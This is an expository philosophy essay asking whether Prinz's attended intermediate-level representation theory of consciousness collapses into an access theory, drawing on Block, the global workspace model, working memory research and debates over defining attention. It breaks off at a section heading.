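# Does Prinz's definition of attention turn his theory of consciousness into an access theory?

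## What do philosophers mean by experience, access and working memory?

A theory of consciousness tries to explain why some brain processes come with experience while many do not. Jesse Prinz, an American philosopher, attributes the difference to attention. On his AIR theory, a perceptual state is conscious when the perceiver attends to it and it belongs to the right level of perceptual processing. Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, objects that such theories treat the mind's use of an experience as part of the experience itself. Much of their dispute depends on what they mean by experience, access and working memory.

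### Experience and access

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you taste coffee or have a toothache. Philosophers take the phrase "something it is like" from Thomas Nagel's 1974 work. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) admitted that he could not define the notion without circularity. He thought people could only point to it with synonyms and examples.

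Block contrasted this with access consciousness, which concerns what a person can do with the content of a state. In his example, someone is deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill runs outside. At noon she suddenly notices the drill and realises that it has been going for some time. On his description, she heard the noise all along, so she had the experience before noon. She gained access to it only at noon, when she became able to complain about the drill, get up to shut the window, or conclude that the roadworks had begun.

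The story explains the two concepts, but it does not prove that experience and access ever occur separately, because people describe the morning differently. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that the information about the noise was directly available to her throughout, but that she did not access it. Someone who identifies experience with access would say that she did not experience the drill until noon. In *Biology versus computation in the study of consciousness* (1997), a reply to his commentators, Block added that such a person may have been raising her voice over the din before she noticed it. This would show that her brain was processing the sound, but not whether she was experiencing it.

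Access consciousness, unlike experience, has an explicit definition. In 1995 Block called a state access-conscious if, because a person is in it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of both action and speech. These conditions are jointly sufficient but not all necessary. Block treated the speech condition as the least important because he wanted chimpanzees to qualify as having access-conscious states, although in practice people's reports are often the best guide to what they can access.

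The words "rational" and "poised" each narrow Block's definition. "Rational" excludes blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients with blindsight say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked whether an X or an O was shown there, some guess correctly far more often than chance would predict. The information influences the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted, so Block did not want to count it as access. "Poised" excludes dormant knowledge, such as the belief most people have about what they ate for breakfast, which they could produce if someone asked. For Block, a poised state is on the verge of use, and a belief that a person would first have to retrieve is not.

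Block also considered access without experience. He imagined a "superblindsighter" who learns to prompt himself, so that facts about the blind part of his visual field come into his thoughts without any visual experience. In 1995 he knew of no actual case. Two years later he suggested a possible one, a patient described by Hartmann and colleagues in 1991. Most of this man's primary visual cortex was gone and he insisted that he was blind, yet he could read single words and recognise faces in one part of his visual field. When asked how he knew, he said things like "It clicks." Block invited other researchers to comment on the case.

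He later dropped the word "poised". Daniel Stoljar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, attributes the change to an objection he sets out in *In Praise of Poise* and calls the modal objection. The 1995 definition defines access by a state's readiness for use, but a state can be ready for use without being conscious in any sense. Tyler Burge's example is a person absorbed in imagining a rainy night in Salisbury. Her thoughts about philosophy are fully available to her reasoning but remain unconscious until she turns to them.

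Block gives roughly this explanation for the change in *Concepts of Consciousness*, a revised version of the 1995 paper. An experience happens at a time, whereas readiness is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. If access is to be the information-processing counterpart of experience, it should also be something that happens. So on the new definition, a representation is access-conscious if the brain broadcasts it for free use in reasoning and for the direct rational control of action, including reporting.

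Stoljar doubts that the new wording helps, because saying that a content is broadcast *for free use* still describes what the rest of the mind could do with it. Block might answer that some system must actually be using the content. But a person can work on a problem for weeks without thinking about it until the solution suddenly occurs to her, and something in her was presumably using the relevant thoughts during that time. Stoljar's point is also relevant to Prinz, who defines attention with the word "available", because philosophers disagree about how much readiness that word implies.

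### The global workspace

The term "broadcast" comes from the global workspace model, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists later developed the model into a theory of the brain. Block (2007) adopts the model as his account of access in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*.

In the model, perceptual systems first produce representations of things like the drill's sound, the other speaker's face and voice, and the pressure of the chair. They produce far more than a person can report or reason about at once, so the representations compete. In the neural version of the model, the competitors are coalitions of neurons in the sensory areas at the back of the head. Signals from the front of the head favour some coalitions over others, and a coalition that becomes dominant activates frontal areas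 through long-range connections. The result is a linked pattern of activity across the front and back.

A representation that wins in this way enters the workspace, a store that holds only a few contents at once. Block calls the systems that draw on this store consuming systems. They include the mechanisms for reporting, reasoning, evaluating, deciding and remembering, and each can use whatever is in the store without further processing. Global broadcast is this availability of a content to all the consuming systems. A blindsight patient's information about the X is not broadcast in this sense, because he has to guess before he can use it.

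On this model, the sound of the drill was active in the woman's auditory system before noon but lost the competition to the conversation. At noon it won, and from then on the same content was available for her complaint, her decision about the window and her later memory of the morning.

In a 2001 paper that Block quotes, Dehaene and his colleague Lionel Naccache sort the information in the nervous system by its relation to the workspace. Some of it can never enter, some is in contact with the workspace and would enter if the person attended to it, and a small part is in the workspace at any given moment. Contents already in the workspace are *accessed*, or encoded, while contents that could enter are *accessible*, or available, whether or not they ever do. Block, however, uses "cognitive accessibility" in 2007 in a narrow sense, for contents already in the workspace. He rejects the broad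 sense as a mark of experience because it would include representations that everyone agrees are unconscious, since attention can amplify those too.

The workspace model can serve as a theory of access alone or as a theory of experience as well. Dehaene and Naccache treat it as both, and hold that people experience only what is in the workspace. But La Manna (2017) points out in *The Functional Role of Phenomenal Consciousness* that the model could be right about access without being right about experience. It could correctly explain how people come to report and reason about their perceptions without explaining what makes those perceptions experiences. Block accepts the model as a theory of access but rejects it as a theory of experience, partly because he thinks people experience more at a time than the workspace can hold.

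### Working memory

Adding 44 and 37 in one's head requires remembering the 11 from the units while adding the tens, then combining the two results. Psychologists call the capacity to do this working memory. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the best-known account of it in 1974. Baddeley's *Working memory* (1992) defines working memory as a brain system that stores and manipulates information for complex tasks such as understanding language, learning and reasoning. Its central executive controls attention, and two subordinate stores hold material for the executive, one for speech sounds and one for visual and spatial information. A person who repeats a telephone number under her breath is using the store for speech sounds.

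Nelson Cowan, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, does not posit separate stores of this kind. Cowan and colleagues (2023) define working memory as the small amount of information that a person can hold in a temporarily heightened state of availability. In Cowan's model, long-term memory contains everything a person has learned. Some part of it is active at any moment, and a narrow focus of attention lies within that active part.

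La Manna, following the philosopher Peter Carruthers, draws on what Baddeley's and Cowan's accounts have in common and describes working memory as a system with three parts: a central executive, the sensory areas of the brain, and the global workspace. Suppose a viewer has to remember a row of letters that appears on a screen and then vanishes. The executive directs attention to the sensory areas that represent the letters. Attention lets those representations into the workspace, and it must keep targeting the same areas after the screen goes blank, or the letters will be lost. On this account, attention sustains activity in the sensory areas that registered the letters, so those areas continue to represent them and no copy is sent to a separate place. Block reads the neuroscience similarly. The frontal region that controls working memory does not seem to store sensory signals itself, but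 maintains representations of colour, shape and motion further back in the brain.

Working memory holds only a few items. George Miller's 1956 paper made seven the famous figure, and people can repeat back about seven digits or words. They do better when they can group items into larger units. Most Americans could easily remember the nine letters FBICIAIRS, for example, because they can group them into the names of three federal agencies. More recent work on visual working memory puts the limit at about four items, or fewer. An item here can be an object together with several of its features. Steven Luck and Edward Vogel found that people could monitor objects for changes in colour, orientation, size and the presence of a gap about as accurately as for a change in just one of these. Later studies found lower limits for more complex objects.

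Some of Block's evidence comes from animals. Marc Hauser and colleagues let free-ranging rhesus monkeys watch two experimenters drop slices of apple, one at a time, into two buckets and walk away. The monkeys overwhelmingly went to the fuller bucket when the choice was between one slice and two, two and three, or three and four. When one bucket held more than four slices, they chose at random, even between three slices and eight. Three and eight are much easier to tell apart than three and four, so the difficulty of the comparison cannot explain the failure. Block's explanation is that eight slices exceeded the capacity of working memory.

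The relation between working memory and the workspace is less settled than the capacity figure. Block treats them as the same thing, and remarks that the word "memory" is a little misleading because people can report an experience while they are still having it. La Manna treats the workspace as only one component of working memory, and counts a content as being in working memory only if attention keeps it in the workspace. So if someone glimpses a shape, names it and immediately forgets it, the shape has been in working memory on Block's usage, but arguably not on La Manna's. Prinz treats working memory as one specific brain system. If Block is right that working memory is the workspace, a theory that ties experience to working memory thereby ties it to reasoning, reporting and planning, but if working memory is a narrower system, the tie to general access needs a separate argument.

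### Causes and constituents

A theory can also tie experience to access either constitutively or causally. Block explains the difference with bananas. Carbohydrate molecules are a constitutive condition of bananas because they are part of what a banana is. Light is a causal condition because bananas contain no light but would not exist without it. Similarly, he says, blood flow to the brain is causally necessary for consciousness, but activity in the upper brainstem is more plausibly part of what being conscious consists in.

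Access might be a cause of experience without being part of it, just as light helps bananas grow without being part of them. Block grants that influence from the front of the brain may almost always help make sensory activity strong enough for experience. But he thinks something else could strengthen it instead, such as feedback loops confined to the back of the head, or even an electrode. If the experience would still occur then, the frontal influence was one of its causes but not part of it. So even a perfect correlation between experience and access in healthy adults would not show that access is part of experience.

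In the sense relevant to the charge against Prinz, an access theory makes the constitutive claim that some form of cognitive access is part of what makes a state an experience. The workspace model is an access theory when its defenders offer it as an account of experience, and Prinz meant his own theory to improve on such accounts.

Prinz holds that attention is part of what makes a perceptual state conscious, and he defines attention as the process that makes perceptual information available to working memory. Does that definition make access part of experience, and so turn his theory into a version of the access theory it was meant to replace?

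## What does Prinz's theory say, and why does it define attention through working memory?

AIR stands for attended intermediate-level representation. "Intermediate-level" tells us which perceptual states can be conscious, and "attended" tells us when they are.

Prinz took the first idea from the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who conjectured in 1987 that visual experience involves representations from the middle of visual processing, not from its beginning or end. In *A neurofunctional theory of visual consciousness* (*Consciousness and Cognition*, 2000), Prinz supported the conjecture with evidence from patients with brain damage and added that attention is also necessary. He thought the result counted against several rival theories, including those on which a state is conscious because the person has a thought about it.

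The 2000 article covered only vision. Prinz dropped "visual" from the title of a chapter first printed in 2005, *A Neurofunctional Theory of Consciousness*. De Brigard and Prinz (2010), in *Attention and consciousness*, then argued that attention is sufficient as well as necessary for a perceptual state to become conscious. Prinz returned to that claim in *Is Attention Necessary and Sufficient for Consciousness?* (2011) and stated the theory most fully in his book *The Conscious Brain* (2012).

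### The intermediate level

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr described seeing as a series of stages that produce increasingly abstract representations. Suppose you are looking down at a red rose in a vase. The first stage produces what Marr called the primal sketch, a record of local features such as short edges and changes in brightness. It contains bits of edge and patches of red, but nothing yet groups the petals together or separates them from the tablecloth.

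The next stage produces the 2½-D sketch, which represents the visible surfaces and their distance and slant relative to the viewer. The rose now appears as a single bounded thing in front of a background, with its nearest petals partly hiding the others. The sketch leaves out the back of the flower, which you cannot see from where you stand.

The last stage produces a 3-D model, which describes the object's shape independently of the viewer's position. The model of the rose stays the same if you walk round the table or switch on a lamp. This helps you recognise the flower, but the model no longer specifies which side is facing you.

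In *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Prinz argues that only the intermediate stage of visual processing matches experience, because we see whole objects from a particular viewpoint. He places low-level vision in the primary visual cortex (V1) and intermediate-level vision in a group of areas from V2 to V7.

Some of his evidence concerns things that V1 registers but people do not see, or the reverse. When two colours alternate quickly enough, people see one blended colour. Low-level vision still treats the colours as distinct, and the blending occurs at the intermediate level. Low-level vision also seems to miss some contours that people see easily. People hardly notice their own blinks, and the suppression that causes this first appears in V3, so activity in V1 cannot explain it.

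High-level vision fits experience better in these respects, but it leaves out too much. Many high-level cells respond the same way to an object whatever its size or position, and whether it faces left or right. A single cell may respond to an entire face. Prinz points out that people can concentrate on one part of a face, so he expects the brain activity behind the experience to have parts as well. This argument is weaker than the one against V1, because a population of cells can preserve details that individual cells ignore.

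People with associative visual agnosia can describe an object or even draw it, but they cannot say what it is. The philosopher Tim Bayne thinks their experience is incomplete, because knowing what a thing is normally forms part of how it looks. Prinz replies that recognition changes experience only indirectly. For example, it can change which part of a picture a person treats as background, or bring to mind an emotion or the sound of a word. Prinz counts all these effects as sensory. He likewise says that people experience thoughts only through images, inner speech and feelings.

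Prinz extends the intermediate level to the other senses. Someone listening to a sentence hears connected words and phrases rather than isolated fragments of sound, but she also hears the speaker's accent and pitch, which aren't part of the abstract meaning. The case is less clear for taste. Christopher Mole, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, notes in his review of *The Conscious Brain* (2013) that Prinz has to rely on anatomy for this sense. Prinz locates conscious taste in part of the insula, a region folded beneath the brain's surface, because that part seems to lie midway along the processing route. He admits that researchers know little about what this part represents.

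Mole also asks whether being intermediate-level helps to *make* a representation conscious. On a modest reading of Prinz, it does not, because consciousness is availability to working memory, and only intermediate-level representations happen to become available in human brains. On an ambitious reading, consciousness is the availability of intermediate-level representations to working memory, so no other kind of representation could be conscious even if it became available.

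Prinz's text supports both readings. He writes that consciousness exists to inform decisions about what to do, and that if it existed for theoretical reasoning, we might be conscious of more abstract representations. This fits the modest reading. But he also suggests that a blindsight patient who seems to attend to things he cannot see may not form intermediate-level representations of them. That could explain why the patient doesn't consciously experience them only if being intermediate is part of what makes a state conscious.

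Mole prefers the modest reading and treats the remark about blindsight as a slip. He cites a young man with schizophrenia who said that the picture he saw was made up of hundreds of pieces, and that he could not tell how far away things were until he had studied them. Mole takes this to be an experience whose content is too fragmentary to count as intermediate. One patient's description is weak evidence, since each piece might itself have been a small surface seen from a point of view. On either reading, availability to working memory is part of Prinz's account of what makes a state conscious, and on the modest reading it is the whole explanation.

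### Why Prinz needs a definition of attention

Prinz says in the book that Jackendoff's conjecture identifies the contents of consciousness but not how they become conscious. The brain can represent things at the intermediate level without the person experiencing them, so some further process is needed, and Prinz proposes that it is attention. He and De Brigard cite studies in which people who were busy comparing the lengths of two lines often failed to see a word or shape that appeared where they were looking.

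At one point in the book, Prinz sums up his view as "consciousness is attention". Whether this is informative depends on what "attention" means. The psychologist William James, who gave the best-known description of attention in 1890, counted the concentration of consciousness as part of its essence. If Prinz used the word in James's sense, he would be explaining consciousness by a process he had already described as conscious. Prinz acknowledges that his claim sounds uninformative to some people, but he replies that attention, unlike consciousness, can be defined without mentioning phenomenal qualities, the features that make up what an experience is like. He tries to define it through working memory.

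This gives Prinz a reason to want a definition of this general kind, but it does not show that the definition should include working memory. To argue that it should, he draws on the tasks psychologists use to study attention.

### The argument from attention tasks

De Brigard and Prinz first consider letting ordinary usage decide what "attention" means, as Mole had done in an earlier paper. One of Mole's cases was a sleeping mother who wakes more readily to her baby's cry than to other sounds. She appears to be attending to the cry while unconscious, which would be a counterexample to Mole's view that attention requires consciousness. Mole asked 16 women to choose the most natural of four descriptions of the case. Most chose the one in which the mother is conscious of the cry but is not paying attention to it.

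De Brigard and Prinz gave the same case to some friends who were not philosophers, but worded the possible answers in terms of consciousness and perception. Most said that the mother could hear the cry although she was not conscious of it. Neither survey was rigorous, but people's answers seem to depend on the wording of the options, so ordinary usage is a poor guide to whether attention and consciousness can occur separately.

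A theorist could instead stipulate a definition. In 1886 the British philosopher Bradley called attention a state that implies "domination or chief tenancy of consciousness", which rules out attention without consciousness. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, in their 1998 book *Inattentional Blindness*, used the word for the process that brings a stimulus to consciousness, so on their definition all consciousness requires attention. De Brigard and Prinz object that each definition settles by stipulation a question that experiments should answer. Nobody could discover an unattended experience if "attention" meant whatever produces experience.

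They instead treat attention as a natural kind, a category whose underlying nature scientists have to discover. Water is a standard example. People could recognise it by its look and feel long before chemists discovered that it was H₂O, and the chemists did not need to consult anyone's concept of water to do so.

De Brigard and Prinz begin their account of attention with what people do when asked to attend. People may focus on one object, track it as it moves, scan a scene, monitor their surroundings or stay vigilant for something that has yet to appear. Attention can also be passive, as when a red dot "pops out" from a field of blue ones. These activities look quite different, since tracking concentrates attention on one thing while monitoring spreads it over many.

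De Brigard and Prinz propose that all these activities make perceptual information available to working memory. When you search for a friend's red coat, an image of the coat guides the search. When a red dot pops out, competition between neighbouring items selects it without any plan of yours. De Brigard and Prinz regard these as different ways of controlling one mechanism, which lets activity in perceptual areas at the back of the brain pass forward to areas involved in short-term storage.

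They hypothesize that many, if not all, of the processes we call attention share this feature, and they are open to the possibility that attention has no single essence. Prinz is more confident in *The Conscious Brain*, where he calls availability to working memory the "only common denominator" of the cases. That is a strong claim, because even if every attention task makes information available to working memory, the tasks may share other features that would define attention equally well.

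### Prinz's wordings and the 2012 formula

Prinz words the definition in several ways. In the book he identifies attention with the processes that "allow information to be encoded in working memory". A few lines away he says that a stimulus becomes available to working memory when someone attends to it, and is unavailable otherwise. In the 2010 article he describes attention as a process that allows information to "propagate from sensory cortices into working memory".

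"Propagate into" suggests that the information reaches working memory, while "allow to be encoded" and "available" require only that it could. Prinz intends the weaker meaning. He and De Brigard treat encoding as a further step that occurs when a person notices what a thing is but need not occur when she merely sees it.

The wordings also differ over whether attention is the process that makes information available to working memory or the availability itself. If information could reach working memory by some other route, it would be available even though nobody had attended to it. De Brigard and Prinz rule this out for perception by saying that perceptual information is accessible to working memory only if attention modulates it. Given that assumption, Prinz can use the two wordings interchangeably.

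In their 2010 article, De Brigard and Prinz say that attention lets perceptual representations "broadcast to working memory centers", and they suspect that this broadcasting is sufficient for experience. They mean a signal sent forward from the sensory areas, which working memory may or may not go on to encode. The word "broadcast" could mislead readers of Block, because global broadcast in his sense requires a content to be in the workspace already.

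According to the full 2012 version of Prinz's theory, a person has an experience exactly when the "vectorwaves" in her brain that carry an intermediate-level representation fire in the gamma range and so make that representation available to working memory. Vectorwaves are patterns of rhythmic activity across populations of neurons. Gamma is a fast rhythm of some tens of cycles per second, which Prinz proposes as the mechanism by which attention makes information available.

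In *Against Unifying Accounts of Attention* (2015), the philosopher Henry Taylor reconstructs how Prinz arrives at this formula. Prinz first defines attention by its function, as availability to working memory. He then looks for the brain areas that perform this function, identifies the property that enables them to do so, and concludes that this property realises attention in the brain. He needs the definition before he turns to the neuroscience because he uses it to decide which areas to examine.

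Taylor thinks this definition covers too much. You have probably believed for years that Canberra is the capital of Australia. You could have used that belief in reasoning or mentioned it in conversation at any time, so it seems to have been available to working memory. But you were not attending to it before you read this paragraph. Prinz might reply that dormant beliefs lack the gamma rhythm and so are not really available. Taylor answers that Prinz first defined availability by its function and then chose gamma because it seemed to realise that function, and that the Canberra belief already appears to meet the functional definition.

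Prinz has a better reply, which does not depend on gamma. The 2010 definition concerns information *from the perceptual systems*, which excludes a stored belief about Canberra. This exclusion is not ad hoc, because Prinz argues in the National Humanities Center essay that people cannot attend to thoughts until they turn them into words, images or emotions, partly because he finds no clear equivalent in thought of pop-out or the other effects that psychologists study in perception. Even if Taylor were right about the word "attention", the AIR theory would not make the dormant belief conscious, because the belief is not an intermediate-level perceptual representation. But the example does show that "available to working memory" cannot define attention without a restriction to perception.

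### Wu's objection

Wayne Wu, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, makes the opposite complaint. In a 2013 blog post, *What is Attention?*, he calls Prinz's account "unduly restrictive". Wu thinks a person can attend to something in order to act on it without using working memory, as when tracking a single object.

Wu himself holds that attention is selection for action, an idea he takes from work by the psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann in the 1980s. He begins with how researchers run experiments. They give a person a task, such as finding a target among distractors, and if she selects the target to perform the task, they conclude that she attended to it. So selecting something for a task is *enough* for attention.

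It is harder to show that attention always involves such selection. A loud bang can grab your attention even when you have no task. Wu replies that people typically orient towards a bang, which counts as action in his broad sense. A reader of the post raised the case of a paralysed patient whose anaesthetic has failed and who cannot help attending to the pain of surgery. Wu suggested that the pain is driving the patient's thoughts, which he also counts as action.

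In his entry on attention for the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (2024), Wu describes attention as a person's selecting a target in order to respond to it. "Action" is broad here, since the responses he lists include encoding an object in memory. On his view, selection for working memory is one variety of attention among many. This gives the attention tasks a common feature other than Prinz's, which challenges the claim that they share only availability to working memory.

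Taylor doubts that Wu's account succeeds either. When you go to a shop to buy soup, your belief that you have a can-opener at home helps guide what you do, but you pay no attention to the can-opener. Taylor concludes that selection for action also covers too much, and that philosophers should stop looking for one property shared by all cases of attention.

Ordinary tracking seems to meet Prinz's condition for attention, which requires only that an object be available for storage in working memory. While you watch a moving ball, you can normally say where it is or decide to remember its colour. Wu describes Prinz's view as selection *for* working memory, and you may be able to follow the ball without storing anything about it. But Prinz doesn't require storage, so the tracking example is less damaging to his view than it first appears. A counterexample would have to involve an object that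 a person tracks but whose perceptual representation is not available to working memory.

Suppose such cases exist, perhaps in someone whose eyes follow a target that she says she cannot see. Wu's account would allow him to call this unconscious attention. Prinz would say that she does not attend to the target in his sense and, as his theory predicts, does not experience it. They would disagree about whether to call this "attention" but could agree about what she experiences. The case would refute the AIR theory only if she *experienced* the target while it remained unavailable to working memory, and nothing in Wu's example suggests that she would.

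Prinz allows that other researchers may define attention differently. He says that those who reject his analysis could drop the term, although he thinks this would be unhelpful. The theory would then be that a perceptual state is conscious when and only when it is an intermediate-level representation available to working memory.

Prinz would still lose some support for his theory if he dropped the word "attention". Tracking is one of the activities that De Brigard and Prinz use to identify attention. If some tracking does not make its object available to working memory, availability is not what all these activities share, and the definition begins to look like the stipulations they reject. The experimental evidence would also be less direct, because psychologists usually control attention by giving people tasks, cues and distractions. Finding that experience comes and goes with attention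 in these experiments supports Prinz only if availability to working memory also comes and goes with attention.

Researchers have since become more doubtful that attention is a single mechanism. At a 2024 Vision Sciences Society symposium on whether to keep the concept, the psychologist Britt Anderson argued that the word "attention" names something that needs explaining but doesn't explain it. The vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz described banning the word in her laboratory for a year. Wu argued that attention is a real phenomenon but not a neural mechanism. In *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis* (2025), Wu blames much of the confusion on researchers who identify attention with many different and poorly specified mechanisms.

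This disagreement with Prinz is partly empirical. In 2013 Wu granted that if neuroscientists found the same mechanism in every attention task, someone might reasonably identify attention with it, though he said he would be surprised if they did. Without such a mechanism, the natural-kind argument for Prinz's definition would fail. Prinz could still maintain that availability to working memory is what makes intermediate-level representations conscious, but he would have to defend that claim without equating this availability with attention.

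## What exactly is the charge that the theory becomes an access theory?

Critics usually put the charge in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Part of what makes a perceptual state an experience is that the person attends to it.
2. To attend to a perceptual state is to make it available to working memory.
3. Working memory is the global workspace, or the gateway to it.
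4. So part of what makes a perceptual state an experience is that it is available to the workspace, either directly or by way of working memory.
5. Availability to the workspace is a form of cognitive access.
6. So a form of cognitive access is part of what makes a perceptual state an experience.

A theory is an access theory if it implies line 6. Prinz supplies premises 1 and 2, and the critic adds premises 3 and 5.

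The words "part of what makes" are important. If premise 1 were only that people never have an experience without attending, access might merely cause experience, the way light makes bananas grow but isn't part of what makes them bananas.

### Where each party can resist

Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme reject premise 1. Block thinks people can experience things they do not attend to, and Lamme explains experience by a kind of activity within the sensory areas. Their reasons count against Prinz's theory, but they do not help Prinz answer the charge. The charge is about what the theory implies, whether or not anyone believes the theory.

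Wu rejects premise 2 because, as he argued in *What is Attention?*, attention does not always involve working memory. Agreeing with Wu would help Prinz little. Even without the word "attention", his theory would make availability to working memory part of experience, and the argument could start from that claim. If Prinz adopted Wu's definition, experience would depend on selecting things in order to respond to them, and Block's 1995 definition of access included the control of action.

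Premise 3 is easier for Prinz to dispute. When Block equated working memory with the workspace, Baars and his colleague Murray Shanahan objected in a commentary that he was conflating the two. Block replied that the disagreement was only about words. He uses the term for the broadcast contents, while Shanahan and Baars seem to prefer it for the activated part of long-term memory.

This choice of words affects the charge. If "working memory" meant the activated part of long-term memory, a content could be in working memory without being ready for report or reasoning. Availability to working memory would then be much weaker than access.

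Prinz uses "working memory" for a specific brain system, so he can deny that it is identical to the workspace. He can less easily deny that working memory is a gateway. He explains it partly through executive control, and Mole quotes him associating such control with "reporting, deliberation and so on", which are the activities that the workspace serves. Carruthers, writing on The Brains Blog, treats "global workspace" and "working memory" as two names for the same thing.

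Octopuses might be an exception. Mole notes that Prinz leaves open whether they and their relatives are conscious, although their working memory can hardly support much reporting or deliberation. If an octopus had experiences, the AIR theory would link them to its working memory but not to most of what Block means by access.

Prinz has replied to premise 5 by distinguishing what working memory has encoded from what it could encode. Defenders of the workspace theory have the opposite complaint. They accept that experience requires access, but think a content has to enter the workspace before anyone experiences it.

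### Metaphysical correlationism

In 2007 Block classified the AIR theory as "a form of metaphysical correlationism" because it requires a connection to working memory.

Correlationism begins as a view about method. Researchers ask people what they are experiencing and look for brain states that match the answers. Some reports may be mistaken, but according to correlationists, only other reports can show this.

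Block explains the two versions of the view with a patient known as G.K. A brain injury prevents G.K. from attending to things on his left when something on his right competes with them, and he then says he does not see a face on the left. But Geraint Rees, a neuroscientist who scanned him, found that the brain area most closely associated with seeing faces was almost as active as when G.K. reported a face. The question is whether G.K. experienced the face without being able to say so.

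An *epistemic* correlationist thinks that G.K. might have experienced the face, but that science cannot settle the question because all evidence about experience ultimately depends on reports. A *metaphysical* correlationist thinks that the access that enables people to report their experiences is part of what an experience is, so G.K. cannot have experienced a face to which he had no access.

Prinz answers as a metaphysical correlationist would, and to that extent Block's label fits him. He holds that G.K. could not attend to the face, so it was not available to his working memory and he did not experience it.

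However, Block applies the label too quickly. By his own distinction, a theory can require a connection to working memory as a cause of experience without making it part of experience. His narrow sense of "cognitive accessibility" also covers only contents already in the workspace, and Prinz does not require the contents of experience to be there. Block described Prinz more carefully when he replied to his commentators, saying that Prinz makes *potential* access a condition of experience. He also acknowledged that his article had not tried to directly rule out the view that potential access is part of what an experience is.

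Another philosopher, David Papineau, rejected the label. Block had quoted his account of how researchers match brain states to reports, but Papineau replied that he was describing the standard method, not his own view, and that he was open to the idea that people may have experiences they cannot access. Prinz could not reply in the same way, because he argues that experience disappears when attention does.

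### Four things "collapse" could mean

The claim that the AIR theory collapses into the workspace theory could mean that the two theories define experience in the same way, that they count the same states as conscious, that both make access part of what experience is, or that both rely on the same brain mechanism. Any of these could be true without all the others being true.

Prinz's theory and the workspace theory define experience differently. Gottlieb (2017) points out in *The collapse argument* that Prinz requires only that a representation be available for encoding in working memory, whereas the workspace theory requires that it actually be encoded.

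Prinz's definition of experience is closer to a definition of access that Stoljar proposes, which restores the word "poised" that Block dropped. For Stoljar, a state is access-conscious when a person is poised to use it in rational thought and action, and is poised because she is attending to its content. If we replace "poised to use it" with "available to working memory" and consider only intermediate-level perception, the result is nearly Prinz's account of experience. Stoljar himself defines experience separately from access, by what it is like to be in a state.

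A small difference remains. Stoljar thinks attention comes in degrees, so someone might attend to a thing too slightly to be poised to do anything about it. Prinz would not call this attention if it made nothing available to working memory.

Two different definitions can apply to the same things. Every animal with a heart might also have kidneys, but having one is not the same as having the other. Similarly, if working memory encoded every perceptual representation available to it, Prinz and the workspace theorists would agree about which intermediate-level states are conscious, even though they define consciousness differently.

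Carruthers's theory shows how close the two sides can come. He holds that experience consists of *nonconceptual* content that the brain broadcasts globally. Nonconceptual content is fine-grained, like an exact shade or the timbre of a voice, whereas concepts sort things into categories. If a friend says "You are welcome in my home", the brain broadcasts the meaning together with the accent and loudness. Carruthers thinks the meaning can causally affect what the experience is like, but isn't part of it. Prinz says much the same about recognition.

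In the comments on The Brains Blog, a reader asked Carruthers how his view differed from Prinz's. Carruthers called this a hard question and said he had not thought about it much. One difference he mentioned was that Prinz "gets the distribution of phenomenal consciousness wrong", so he thinks the two theories at least disagree about where experience occurs.

Carruthers also said that attention is necessary but not sufficient for broadcast, because some representations are too faint for attention to lift them over the threshold. This conflicts with Prinz's view that attention is sufficient for an intermediate-level state to be conscious only if some representation is strong enough to enter working memory but does not enter. If a representation is too faint to enter, it is not available to working memory, so Prinz would deny that the person was attending to it in his sense.

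Access could accompany every experience as a consequence of it, without being part of it. Stoljar discusses a suggestion like this by Anthony Atkinson and Martin Davies, on which a pain in your leg is ready to guide what you say and do *because* you feel it.

Block says that, on the opposite view, experience is like sunburn. The same skin damage counts as sunburn if the sun caused it but not if a fire did. Similarly, some philosophers think a brain state counts as an experience only if it has the right connection to rational choice. If availability is part of experience on Prinz's theory, then activity in the visual areas is an experience partly because of its connection to working memory.

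To test this reading, suppose a surgeon cuts every path from the visual areas to working memory, but the visual neurons keep firing in the gamma rhythm. The experience stops if availability is part of it, but may continue if experience is the neural process that normally produces availability.

Some of Prinz's remarks favour the process. In his commentary on Block's 2007 article, he identified the neural correlate of consciousness with the process that "underwrites accessibility". Gottlieb makes the related point that availability is a disposition, and dispositions normally have a basis. Salt, for example, dissolves in water because of its chemical structure. For Prinz, the basis of availability is attention. Gottlieb also argues that this makes AIR a higher-order theory, on which a state is conscious because the person is aware of it, but that is a separate charge.

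Other remarks favour availability. In the 2012 formula, the representations become available to working memory as well as firing in the gamma range. Mole also quotes Prinz's claim that the neurons involved play psychological roles that are "essential for consciousness".

Mole nevertheless concludes that Prinz is explaining how brains produce experience, not what experience is. He compares this to explaining that duct tape holds a particular piece of furniture together, although furniture in general doesn't need tape. His evidence is Prinz's statement that the link between gamma vectorwaves and attended intermediate-level representations is not necessary. But that statement is about how the brain *realises* attention. A different rhythm could realise it, and availability might still be part of what experience is.

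The reading on which availability is part of experience fits the structure of Prinz's theory better, because his definition of attention comes before his neuroscience. He could avoid the charge by identifying experience with the gamma process whether or not that process made anything available, but then he could no longer use his definition of attention to say what experience is.

In another post on The Brains Blog, from 2015, Carruthers describes a network of brain areas that controls attention. One part of it, in the parietal cortex, sends signals that strengthen some activity in the sensory areas and suppress the rest. Carruthers argues that people need these same signals both to perceive something consciously and to get it into working memory. Part of his evidence is that people do worse on memory tasks when researchers disrupt the sensory areas with magnetic pulses.

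If Carruthers is right, Prinz and the workspace theorists can appeal to the same attentional mechanism. That would not show that entry into working memory is part of experience, because one mechanism can have two effects without either being part of the other. Two access theories can also appeal to different mechanisms, one to a gamma rhythm and the other to long-range connections between the back and front of the brain.

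The numbered argument requires only that access be *part of experience*. Prinz's theory need not match the workspace theory in its definition, its list of conscious states or its mechanism. If availability is part of experience for Prinz, the remaining question is whether availability counts as access.

### Availability in two steps

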